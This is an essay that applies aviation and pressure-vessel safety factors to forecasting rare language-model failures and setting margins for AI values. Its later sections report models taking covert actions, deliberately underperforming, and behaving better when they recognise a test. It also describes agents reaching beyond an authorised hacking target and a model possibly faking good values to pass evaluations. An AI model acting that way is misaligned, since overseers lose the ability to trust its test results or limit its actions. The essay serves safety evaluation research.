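A pass or fail result gives little information about a language model's behaviour. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is like measuring how far a wing bends as well as checking whether it breaks.

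Their forecast starts from the elicitation probability p of each test query and has three steps:

1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and can take any value, so a forecast made on this scale always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory predicts such a line if the tail belongs to the Gumbel family.
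3. In a deployment of n queries, the worst should score about as high as the top 1/n of all queries. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about 1.7 percent of the time. A tester who drew one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

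Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024. For misuse, they generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the model's probability of producing one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. They then simulated a developer who sees only 100 to 1,000 requests and must predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000.

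In another experiment, closer to a value test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under each of 100,000 generated system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. The questions offered the model a chance to gain power, avoid being switched off or move its own weights elsewhere. The table compares the forecasting errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

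| What the forecast predicts | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
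| The same, when no tested prompt exceeded 50 percent | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50 percent | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The small errors for misaligned choices are encouraging, especially where the tests had given no clear warning. But they come from synthetic questions with two possible answers, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently when it can write freely.

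For the worst misuse query, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28 percent of forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Many of those errors concern probabilities so small that they hardly matter, because the average gap between forecast and true probability was under two percentage points. Still, a tenfold error is far larger than the 1.5 safety factor used for aircraft can cover.

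Nobody has checked the method at the scale where developers need it. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a few thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect forecasts for billions of queries to need only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, but small errors in the slope build up. In the example with 1,000 test queries, the forecast for the worst of 100 million is about 30 percent. If the exponent shrank by a fifth at each step instead of a third, the figure would be about 5 percent, and it is hard to tell a fifth from a third with only ten queries.

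### Measuring the risk of a single query

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repeating the query takes tens of thousands of answers. For this reason, most of the misuse forecasts relied on fixed sentences, though a harmful answer can take many forms.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model, for example by weakening the internal activity associated with refusal, and draw k answers from it. Then they correct for the change:

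estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe model)

Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the real model is on average 5,000 times less likely to give each one. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.0002 of a failure, so the estimated risk is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would include a harmful one only about 5 percent of the time.

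The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers on harmful requests and on questions that invite flattery or made-up facts. It needs access to the model's weights, and a language model still does the grading. Angell and colleagues tested it only on fairly small open models and single exchanges, so its value for agents on long tasks is unknown.

Their plain sampling also shows that testing one answer per request misses most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 percent of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached only 63.9 percent, so the safety ranking of the two models depends on how many answers the tester samples.

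Rewording had even larger effects. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4's rate of harmful answers to a request for ways to spread xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19 percent under the worst paraphrase. Like the results from renaming tools in PropensityBench, this is evidence against relying on a single wording to measure how a model behaves in a situation.

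To extend the estimate from single queries to a whole deployment, they use F(τ), the share of test queries whose risk is at or below a threshold τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, the same arithmetic as for an agent's repeated actions. They tested this on 7,725 paraphrases, using 30 percent to predict the other 70 percent. They call the predictions reliable but don't give an average error.

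This test is easier than predicting a real deployment. The formula uses the observed shares and doesn't extend the tail, so F(τ) equals 1 for any τ above the riskiest query in the test, and the predicted chance of a query above that level is zero, however large the deployment. The "unseen" queries were probably also very similar to the tested ones. If the researchers split the paraphrases individually at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had some of its 25 versions in both sets. The method may contribute more by supplying better probabilities for the kind of forecast Jones and colleagues make.

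### When use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. The 3/n bound also requires independent trials. Jones and colleagues state the same-distribution assumption explicitly and suggest that developers build their tests from past usage or small trial releases, but they add that usage may still change over time.

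Engineers can transfer results from one environment to another because they can measure both on a common scale, such as gust speed. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody knew how to describe the "stress" of a program's environment well enough to do this for software. A software test result therefore applies only to the mix of situations that produced it. AI deployments can differ from that mix in ways that aircraft operations mostly don't.

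An agent chooses many of its own situations. Suppose an administrator's password is visible to the agent in one job in 10,000, and testers reproduce this frequency in prepared scenarios. An agent that searches every folder when a task stalls will find passwords much more often, so the frequency of hard situations depends partly on the dispositions under test. Aviation has a mild version of this problem, since crews steer around storms they can see and the gust records reflect their caution. A tester can let the agent run complete jobs, so that its earlier actions affect the situations it meets later. The thousands of actions within a job are not independent, so each job then counts as one trial and the number of trials drops sharply.

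Users who search for failures deliberately change the mix of queries. They can repeat a refused request until the model complies, or try paraphrases and keep the one that works best. Once somebody finds a wording that works, others can copy it, so a query that made up one in a million of yesterday's traffic may arrive 50,000 times today. Gusts, by contrast, do not become more common after one damages a wing. Developers can search for such queries before release, but Jones and colleagues note that this may find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others entirely.

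New options are harder to account for. If a company connects an agent to its payment system six months after the tests, the test distribution gave that situation a probability of zero. Extending the tail doesn't cover it, because the tail describes rarer examples of the same kinds of query. The FAA could tell from the drawings that the A380's size was a novel feature. A developer can likewise recognise a new tool in advance, but not an option that the agent discovers on its own. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the range of possible inputs is effectively unbounded, so no set of tests can "close the denominator of the failure probability".

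A developer can at least calculate how unfamiliar queries affect the bound. Let ε be the fraction of queries that come from situations unlike any in the test, and assume that the system could fail on every one of them. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then (1 − ε) × 3/n + ε. With 10,000 clean tests and one query in 1,000 unfamiliar, the bound rises from 0.03 percent to 0.13 percent, and the possible failures at 100 million queries a day rise from 30,000 to about 130,000. More clean tests of familiar situations cannot bring the daily figure below 100,000. To reduce it further, the developer has to test the unfamiliar situations, find other evidence about them, or limit what the agent can reach so that fewer of them occur.

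## Setting the size of the margin

Any estimate of the hardest conditions in use may be too low, so aircraft engineers multiply limit load by 1.5. Nobody calculated that number, so AI developers have no calculation to repeat with different data.

### Where 1.5 came from

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to carry about five times his own weight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of US Air Force practice, begins with that letter. By the 1920s American engineers assumed a safety factor of about 2, meaning that a structure could carry twice the greatest load a pilot would probably reach. They had few measurements to support this, and no rule limited pilots to half the design load. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a pursuit aircraft and recorded a load factor of 7.8. Its designers had allowed for 8.5, so the actual safety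 factor on that flight was 1.09.

The US Army Air Corps then had loads measured on another pursuit aircraft, the PW-9, in pull-ups, rolls and dives. The loads on the tail came to about two-thirds of the design values. One report on these flights assumed that a factor of 2 was necessary and concluded that designers should raise the design loads. Another assumed a factor of 1.5 and found that the measurements fitted it. Muller and Schmid add that the whole aircraft had reached a load factor of 9 against a design value of 12, which would have supported a factor of 1.33. Nobody could show statistically that 2 or 1.5 was right.

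The Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and for the whole structure in March 1934. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) reports that engineers had noticed that aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps specification, later said the number came from an opinion about what service flying was like. Shanley, who worked for the civil authority, liked 1.5 because it allowed pilots higher loads than a factor of 2 would and did not penalize existing aircraft.

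Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, reject some engineers' belief that 1.5 is simply the ratio between the stress that breaks aluminium and the stress that permanently bends it. The alloy with that ratio came into use after the Air Corps had adopted the factor for tails, and the aluminium alloy used before it would have given about 1.7.

The Air Corps introduced the factor of 1.5 together with the diagram of permitted speeds and load factors. Pilots had to stay inside the diagram, and the engineers did not intend the factor to protect those who ignored its limits. To cover the highest load factors on record, designers would have had to raise the ultimate load factor to 15.75, which the engineers rejected because the aircraft would have been too heavy.

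The evidence for a safety factor of 1.5 was that many aircraft with roughly that much spare strength had not broken up. This evidence was fairly strong because pilots had pulled hard enough to use most of the permitted load, and structural failures are hard to miss. AI developers could collect the same kind of evidence from systems in use. It would be much weaker if those systems rarely met hard situations, or if nobody noticed when one of them hid a mistake.

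### What the factor is meant to cover

Zipay and colleagues wrote their history because they kept meeting engineers who misunderstood the factor. In their account, it covers accidental loads above limit load, bending above limit load that could endanger the structure, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analyst assumed. It is not meant to cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in the strength of the metal or manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes. The extra strength might by luck save an aircraft with a misdrilled hole, but engineers have separate procedures for each of these problems.

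Others define it much more broadly. In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering centre, considered reducing the factor because newer alloys began to bend at loads closer to their breaking point. He dropped the idea when colleagues explained that the factor allowed for many uncertainties, including fatigue and inaccurate stress analysis. *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)*, a bulletin on US military requirements, calls the same 1.5 by a newer name, the "factor of uncertainty", and describes it as compensating for problems in design, manufacture and maintenance.

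The narrow definition is safer in practice. An engineer who knows about a misdrilled hole and accepts it "because of the factor" has used up strength that a pilot may need in a storm. A developer can do the same by leaving a gap between tested and permitted conditions, then counting on it to cover harder jobs, a weak grader and the possibility that the model recognised the test. Each of these could use up the whole gap. NASA managers went further before the Challenger launch, when they claimed "a safety factor of three" for a seal that should not have eroded at all.

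Aircraft sometimes exceed limit load. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in a gust considerably above its design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and reached about 5 g before the captain regained control, although an airliner normally has to withstand only 3.75 g at ultimate load.

Zipay and colleagues estimate that reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 takes only 4 percent off the weight of an aircraft's structure. They illustrate the added risk with a simple model in which loads follow a bell curve around zero, limit load is three standard deviations out, and the structure always breaks exactly at ultimate load. With a factor of 1.5, the structure breaks at 4.5 standard deviations, which a load exceeds about 3 times in a million. With 1.4, it breaks at 4.2, which a load exceeds about 13 times in a million, so the risk roughly quadruples.

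The risk calculated by this method depends heavily on the estimate of limit load. If limit load is only two standard deviations from the mean, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at three, and the risk is about 1,350 in a million, roughly 400 times the earlier figure. A buyer therefore learns very little from a factor of 1.5 unless the seller also says how rare the limit load is. If nobody has estimated an AI system's hardest situations well, the buyer would learn almost nothing from the factor.

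A safety factor can lose its justification as more programmes adopt it, as NASA's factor of 1.4 for spacecraft shows. Air Force engineers proposed it for one booster, together with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. Later programmes kept the 1.4 and dropped the 1.1, though they added other safeguards, such as updating the flight software on launch day to reduce loads. Similarly, NASA first accepted a factor of 2.0 for small modifications to payloads that had already passed tests, but engineers gradually came to treat it as permission not to test a structure at all. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a high factor cannot make up for a wrong analysis.

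### Pressure vessels

Pressure-vessel engineers apply their safety factor to the strength of the material. Under the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a designer divides the steel's tensile strength, the stress at which it breaks, by a safety factor, and its yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, by 1.5. The stress at working pressure must not exceed the lower of the two results.

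Suppose a steel breaks at 70,000 pounds per square inch and yields at 38,000. Division 1 of the code, which covers ordinary vessels, divides the tensile strength by 3.5, which gives 20,000, and the yield strength by 1.5, which gives about 25,300. The designer may use the lower figure, 20,000. Until 1999 the factor on tensile strength was 4, and the limit would have been 17,500. The change to 3.5 lets the same vessel have walls about an eighth thinner.

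The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) attributes the reduction to half a century of progress in steelmaking, welding, inspection and the understanding of fracture. ASME did not change the factor of 1.5 on yield strength. So the committee reduced the margin because it judged that steel and welds had become more predictable and that inspectors would catch more defects, not because it had decided to accept more risk.

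A designer who does more analysis may use a smaller factor. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) compares the rules in Division 1 and Division 2. Division 2, unlike Division 1, requires checks for damage that builds up over repeated loading, and its factor on tensile strength is only 2.4 for Class 2 vessels. For the steel above, that factor gives a limit of about 29,200. The limit from the yield strength, 25,300, is lower, so it now applies.

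| ASME rules, 2021 edition | Factor on tensile strength | Minimum test pressure with water | Minimum test pressure with gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | 3.5 | 1.3 times the maximum working pressure | 1.1 times |
| Division 2, Class 2 | 2.4 | 1.25 times | 1.15 times |

(The Division 2 test pressures also include a correction for temperature. ASME's *BPVC Section VIII-Rules for Construction of Pressure Vessels Division 1* (2025) is the current edition of the first set.)

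The pressure tests use much smaller multiples than the design factors. At 1.3 times working pressure, the steel in the example carries at most 26,000 pounds per square inch, and it would break at 70,000. The test can reveal a bad weld, but the claim that the vessel would hold up to 3.5 times its working stress depends on data about the steel.

Whether a safety factor is large depends on what it multiplies. To allow for uncertainty about how long a vessel will last, ASME's fatigue rules used a factor of 20 on the number of loading cycles and a factor of 2 on stress. Lower and colleagues report that the two give about the same protection, because a vessel survives many more cycles when the stress is slightly lower. For an AI system, twice the tested number of messages could likewise be a very different margin from twice the tested strength of temptation.

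### Parts that need more

Some parts of an aircraft are less predictable than others. Under 14 CFR 23.2265, an FAA rule for small aeroplanes, the manufacturer must determine a special factor of safety for any part that has an uncertain critical design value, is likely to deteriorate before its normal replacement, or varies appreciably in strength because of uncertainties in manufacture or inspection.

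The airliner rules give numbers for some of these. A fitting that joins two parts needs an extra factor of 1.15, for a total of 1.725 (1.5 × 1.15), unless the manufacturer has proved its strength by tests to limit and ultimate load under realistic conditions. An unusual type of hinge bearing on a control surface needs a factor of 6.67 on the strength of its softest material, unless it has been properly investigated. In both cases the manufacturer can avoid adding the extra strength by testing or investigating the part.

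An AI system's values would qualify for a special factor on all three grounds, because their strength is uncertain, they may drift during a long job, and they vary with wording, as PropensityBench showed by renaming tools. The rule requires a manufacturer to set the factor by taking account of the inspection method, the share of parts sampled, and the control of materials and processes. A developer who doubled the margin "to be safe" without comparable checks would not be following this method.

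### Why scatter matters more than the factor

Scatter is the variation in loads and strengths from one case to another, and without it a factor can't be converted into a chance of failure. The standard way to do so is the reliability index, which compares the gap between average strength and average load with the combined scatter:

β = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)

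The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If strength and load are independent and both follow bell curves, the probability of failure is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of −β.

If a structure has a mean load of 1.0, a mean strength of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for each, β is 0.5 ÷ √0.02, or about 3.54, and the probability of failure is about 0.0002. If the standard deviation of the strength is 0.3 instead, β falls to 0.5 ÷ √0.1, or about 1.58, and the probability of failure rises to about 0.06. The safety factor is 1.5 in both cases, but the second structure is nearly 300 times as likely to fail.

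The factor needed to make up for this depends on whether the scatter grows with the strength. If the standard deviation stays at 0.3, a factor of about 2.1 brings the risk back to 0.0002. If the standard deviation is always a fifth of the mean strength, the factor has to be 3.5. A developer who knows the average strength of a system's values but has only a rough idea of the scatter can't tell which factor to use.

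The results also depend on the shape of the curves. With a factor of 2 and both deviations at 0.1, two bell curves give a failure probability below one in a trillion. With the same means and deviations, lognormal curves, which are asymmetric and exclude values below zero, give about 2 in 10 billion, more than 250 times higher. An engineer with a few dozen measurements could not tell which shape is right.

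### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

The idea of working from probabilities is old. In *A Philosophy of Strength Factors*, Pugsley (1944) wanted to connect factors with accident rates by allowing for how often loads of each size occur and how much strength varies between aircraft of the same design. Statistical methods were still relatively new in the field when Ebner (1957) compared American, British, French and German factors in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*.

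The case for probabilistic design is that using a single safety factor makes some parts far safer than others. In the example above, a factor of 1.5 can leave a risk of failure of either 0.0002 or 0.06. An engineer who designs for a chosen probability can remove weight from the safer part and add it to the riskier one.

In *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?*, Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson (2011) conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Safety factors protect against higher loads than expected, weaker material than expected, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often put probabilities on the first two. They usually can't put sensible probabilities on the others, and a calculation that leaves them out makes the structure look safer than it is.

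Zipay and his co-authors would remove weak material, bad analysis and most human error from this list, since other procedures deal with them. That is reasonable in an industry that has such procedures. Muller and Schmid expected engineers to use reliability methods more and more, but thought airframes would still need some factor of safety because it covers so many contingencies.

For AI values, the argument favours Doorn and Hansson. The theory of how a trained disposition fails is very incomplete, and dispositions may fail in ways that no test has produced. These are probably larger risks than ordinary variation between situations, so a developer who reported a failure probability of 0.0002 from the formula would have left out most of the risk. But a safety factor would not automatically do better, because it has to be large enough to cover the unknown risks, and aviation learned that 1.5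 was enough only by flying.

### The margins in AI policy

AI companies and regulators have used margins, mainly for capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gives the clearest number. The company promised to have certain safeguards in place before its models reached dangerous levels of ability, and it aimed to make its warning tests trigger early enough to leave a sixfold buffer of effective compute before that point. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic would test a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months.

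Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute, and the warning test should trigger at 100. In the worst case, testers examine the model just before 100 and find nothing. They test again just before 400, and the warning test triggers. The dangerous level is then about 1.5 times the model's current effective compute (600/400).

This equals aviation's factor by coincidence. If ability grows with the logarithm of compute, the fourfold interval between tests uses up 77 percent of the buffer. Anthropic wanted the buffer to be larger than the interval so that training could continue during the tests, and that training would use up some of the remaining 23 percent. The rest has to cover any abilities that testers fail to bring out.

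Anthropic replaced this arrangement in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. It kept the fourfold increase as one trigger for a full assessment and extended the time limit from three months to six. It dropped the fixed sixfold buffer, the only margin with a published number, after about a year. Testers instead had to judge whether a model was far enough below the dangerous level, using informal forecasts of how much it might improve before the next round. Since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, the policy has centred on safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate.

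The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires a margin without giving a number. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree, under Measure 4.1, to set criteria for acceptable risk and to apply them with a "safety margin" that suits the risk. The margin has to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
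- the assessment itself, for example if testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities, or if similar assessments have been wrong before;
- the safeguards, which somebody might get around or switch off.

Leaving out the number is defensible, because a single figure for every risk would have no more basis than the 2.0 of the 1920s. But it lets two companies satisfy the measure with very different margins, and an outsider can't easily say that either is too small. The reference to the accuracy of earlier assessments is the most useful part, because it calls for measuring scatter, though the Code doesn't use that word.

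Anthropic's buffer guards against capabilities that nobody has noticed yet, but not against failures of values. A model trained with six times more compute can usually do more, so compute is a rough guide to capability. It is not a similar guide to honesty, which may improve or get worse as models grow, and a model can start to misbehave in a new situation without any additional training. The EU Code comes somewhat closer to covering values. Its risk levels must refer to capabilities, but companies may also include propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. A company that included them would need a margin for values and would have to choose its size.

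### What data would justify a number for values

A developer would first need a scale on which multiplication makes sense. The scale proposed earlier for the program-repairing agent, the share of its score that it loses by being honest, stops at 100 percent. If real jobs reach 80 percent, a test at 1.5 times that level would require the agent to lose 120 percent of its score, which is impossible. The developer could instead use the number of hours that being honest adds to the agent's work, which has no upper limit, provided that this scale passes the same checks for order and continuity.

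The developer also has to define the breaking point, because an agent misbehaves at some rate rather than simply breaking or holding as a wing does. The developer might say that the agent's values have failed at the lowest level where it misbehaves in more than one run in 1,000. Showing that the rate at one level is below this takes about 3,000 runs without misconduct.

Suppose that being honest takes the agent 10 extra hours on average in real jobs, with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and that its breaking point averages 15 hours. These are the numbers from the earlier example multiplied by ten. If the breaking point also has a standard deviation of 1 hour, the risk that a job exceeds the breaking point is about 0.0002. If the breaking point's standard deviation is 3 hours, the risk is about 0.06.

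To find out how much the breaking point varies, the developer has to measure it repeatedly while changing details that should not matter, such as the wording, the tool names and the kind of program. Ten measurements are far too few. If they show a standard deviation of 1 hour, the 95 percent interval still extends to about 1.8 hours, and a standard deviation that large would raise the risk from 0.0002 to about 0.008. With 100 measurements, the interval extends to about 1.2 hours and the risk to about 0.0006. At six levels per measurement and 3,000 runs per level, 100 measurements take 1.8 million runs, which is expensive but conceivable for one-hour tasks and infeasible for month-long ones.

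Even then, the data describe only one trained model. Pugsley could treat aircraft of the same design as separate samples, since a weak one would break while the others kept flying. All copies of a released model have the same weights, so if training produces a weak model, every copy is weak. To learn how often that happens, the developer would have to repeat the training several times and measure each result. Nobody is likely to pay for this with the largest models, though smaller models trained by the same method could give a rough idea.

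Finally, the developer needs a record of past predictions. Before each release, it would write down the breaking point it expected in use, and afterwards compare that with what the monitors found. If the predictions were usually within 20 percent, a factor of 1.5 might be defensible for similar systems in similar jobs. If they missed as widely as Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst misuse query, 1.5 would be far too small. Such a record takes many releases to build, and each new training method may make the earlier entries less relevant.

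## Testing out to the margin

Choosing a margin of 1.5 doesn't show that a structure has it. Aircraft manufacturers check by building a complete airframe that will never fly, fixing it in a rig and pulling on it until it has carried ultimate load or broken. AI developers have similar tests. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes pushing a system to the edge of its intended conditions and beyond, with examples such as a self-driving car's vision in bad weather. Those examples concern performance. Testing values this way is harder, mainly because a model may detect that it is being tested.

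### Loading an airframe on the ground

*Static testing of a A400M complete structure* describes tests on a military transport aircraft in which engineers raise the load progressively to limit load, then to ultimate load, and then until part of the structure breaks. The manufacturer learns from the last stage how much stronger the airframe is than required, which may allow better performance later.

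Boeing tested its 777X airliner this way in September 2019. According to *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*, a Seattle Times report reprinted by AviationPros, weighted pulleys bent the wings up by more than 28 feet, compared with about 9 feet at most in normal flight, while other forces bent the nose and tail down. Boeing also pressurised the cabin to about 10 pounds per square inch, which this kind of test doesn't usually require. Together the loads imitated a manoeuvre at a load factor of 3.75. To pass, the structure had to hold for three seconds. Engineers in a control room followed live stress and deflection readings from instruments all over the surface, with six FAA observers present.

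The readings taken during a test matter as much as its result. If the airframe bends as far as the engineers calculated at every step, the test supports the calculation, which also covers untested conditions. The 2010 edition of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules required manufacturers to show strength in each critical loading condition, but allowed them to use analysis for kinds of structure on which experience had shown the method to be reliable. Manufacturers also had to correct many test results for material strength, since the metal in one specimen may be stronger than the metal in later aircraft.

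The probabilities that Jones and colleagues measured are one counterpart of deflection for an agent. Another is the share of runs in which the agent, in its written reasoning, considered hiding a fault, even if it then reported the fault.

### Two structures that broke just short

In February 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 broke in a static test in France. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reported that it had already carried limit load. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* put the failure at 145 percent of limit load, 3.3 percent short of the target, with the wing bent more than 24 feet. The 145 percent figure is the bottom of a range. Airbus's engineering chief, Alain Garcia, quoted in HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests*, said the wing broke between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load, and ATW's *Other News* (2006) also reported that it broke as the load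 was rising between those two levels.

Flight International reported that Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority shareholder EADS, ruled out repeating the test and expected minor local reinforcement at most. Engineers from Airbus and the European and American regulators were to review the failure. Both regulators certified the aircraft that December.

The 777X broke at 1.48 times limit load, 99 percent of ultimate load. Boeing confirmed a problem at about 99 percent, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Boeing confirms investigation into 777X load testing problems*. Extreme compression buckled the aluminium skin on the underside of the fuselage, just behind the wing. The cabin pressure then tore the skin up the side and blew out a passenger door. An FAA engineer, speaking anonymously to the Seattle Times, thought this barely counted as a failure. Boeing could compare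 its readings up to 99 percent with its computer models, strengthen the weak area and show by analysis that the change covered the remaining 1 percent.

| Aircraft | Multiple of limit load | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 (1995) | 1.54 | Boeing kept going past the target until the wings broke |
| Airbus A380 (2006) | Between 1.45 and 1.5 | The wing broke during the last rise in load |
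| Boeing 787 | 1.5 | Boeing stopped at the target and eased the wings back |
| Boeing 777X (2019) | 1.48 | The fuselage broke just before the target |

The original 777 and the 777X broke at loads within about 4 percent of each other, the original above the required load and the 777X below it. It makes sense not to repeat the test after such a small shortfall, because engineers can calculate the effect of thicker metal, and adding it leaves most of the airframe unchanged.

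Suppose a developer wants an agent to stay honest even when honesty requires up to 15 extra hours of work, but the agent starts hiding faults at 14.8. This shortfall is proportionally the same as the 777X's, but the developer can't make the agent more honest at that point alone. Retraining may change the model's behavior anywhere, even in situations it handled well before, so the developer has to repeat the tests the model had already passed.

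### One specimen or every vessel

Pressure-vessel makers test every vessel they build to find bad welds, and the sound vessels go into service. Breaking one airframe measures the strength of the design, but it can't reveal a misdrilled hole in the fortieth aircraft off the line, so inspectors have to find defects like that.

Copies of a released model have identical weights, so in this respect an AI developer is better off than either industry. Testers can push one copy until it misbehaves, reset it and repeat the test thousands of times, and the results apply to every copy that runs under the same conditions.

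But customers change those conditions. One might connect the agent to a payment system, and another might write a system prompt telling it never to leave a job unfinished. Either change may move the point at which the agent starts to misbehave. It would be sensible to borrow from both industries by searching extensively for each newly trained model's breaking point, then briefly testing each customer's set-up at slightly more than the expected load. Three thousand runs without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate in that set-up is below about 0.1 percent. The test might catch a badly written system prompt, but it wouldn't measure how much more load the agent could take before misbehaving.

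### The anti-scheming tests

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reports the closest AI experiment to a static test, in which AI systems were tested for deception. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The researchers measured covert actions, a broader category that is easier to observe and includes secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

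Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason, before acting, from written principles that forbid covert action. They then ran 26 evaluations, spanning more than 180 environments, designed to differ greatly from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. The training did not eliminate covert actions, and the researchers found more misbehaviour when they searched for it.

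A thirtyfold drop in the rate in unfamiliar situations is good evidence that training teaches more than habits tied to particular circumstances, but it is less informative about margins. The 26 evaluations resemble many different loading conditions and share no scale of severity, so the 0.4 percent rate doesn't show how much harder a situation would have to be before the rate climbed again.

The researchers also found that the models' reasoning often mentioned being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the models' awareness of being tested and more common when they reduced it, so they could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

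Suppose a model correctly classifies 95 percent of tests as tests and mistakes the rest for real work. It never misbehaves when it classifies a task as a test, but misbehaves in 8 percent of the tasks it classifies as real. Its misbehaviour rate in testing would be 0.4 percent. If it classifies only 10 percent of real jobs as tests, its rate in use would be 7.2 percent. That is 18 times the measured rate, so a safety factor of 1.5 would be far too small.

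### When the result is zero

OpenAI has since reported an even better figure. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent.

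*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model could pass this test while faking good values. The test uses difficult hacking exercises in which a model succeeds by retrieving a hidden "flag", and the testers put a second flag in the surrounding software as bait.

Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that reports its safety tests, to clarify which evaluations it had built after training. The timing matters because a developer who trains a model against a test may improve only the behavior that test measures. OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

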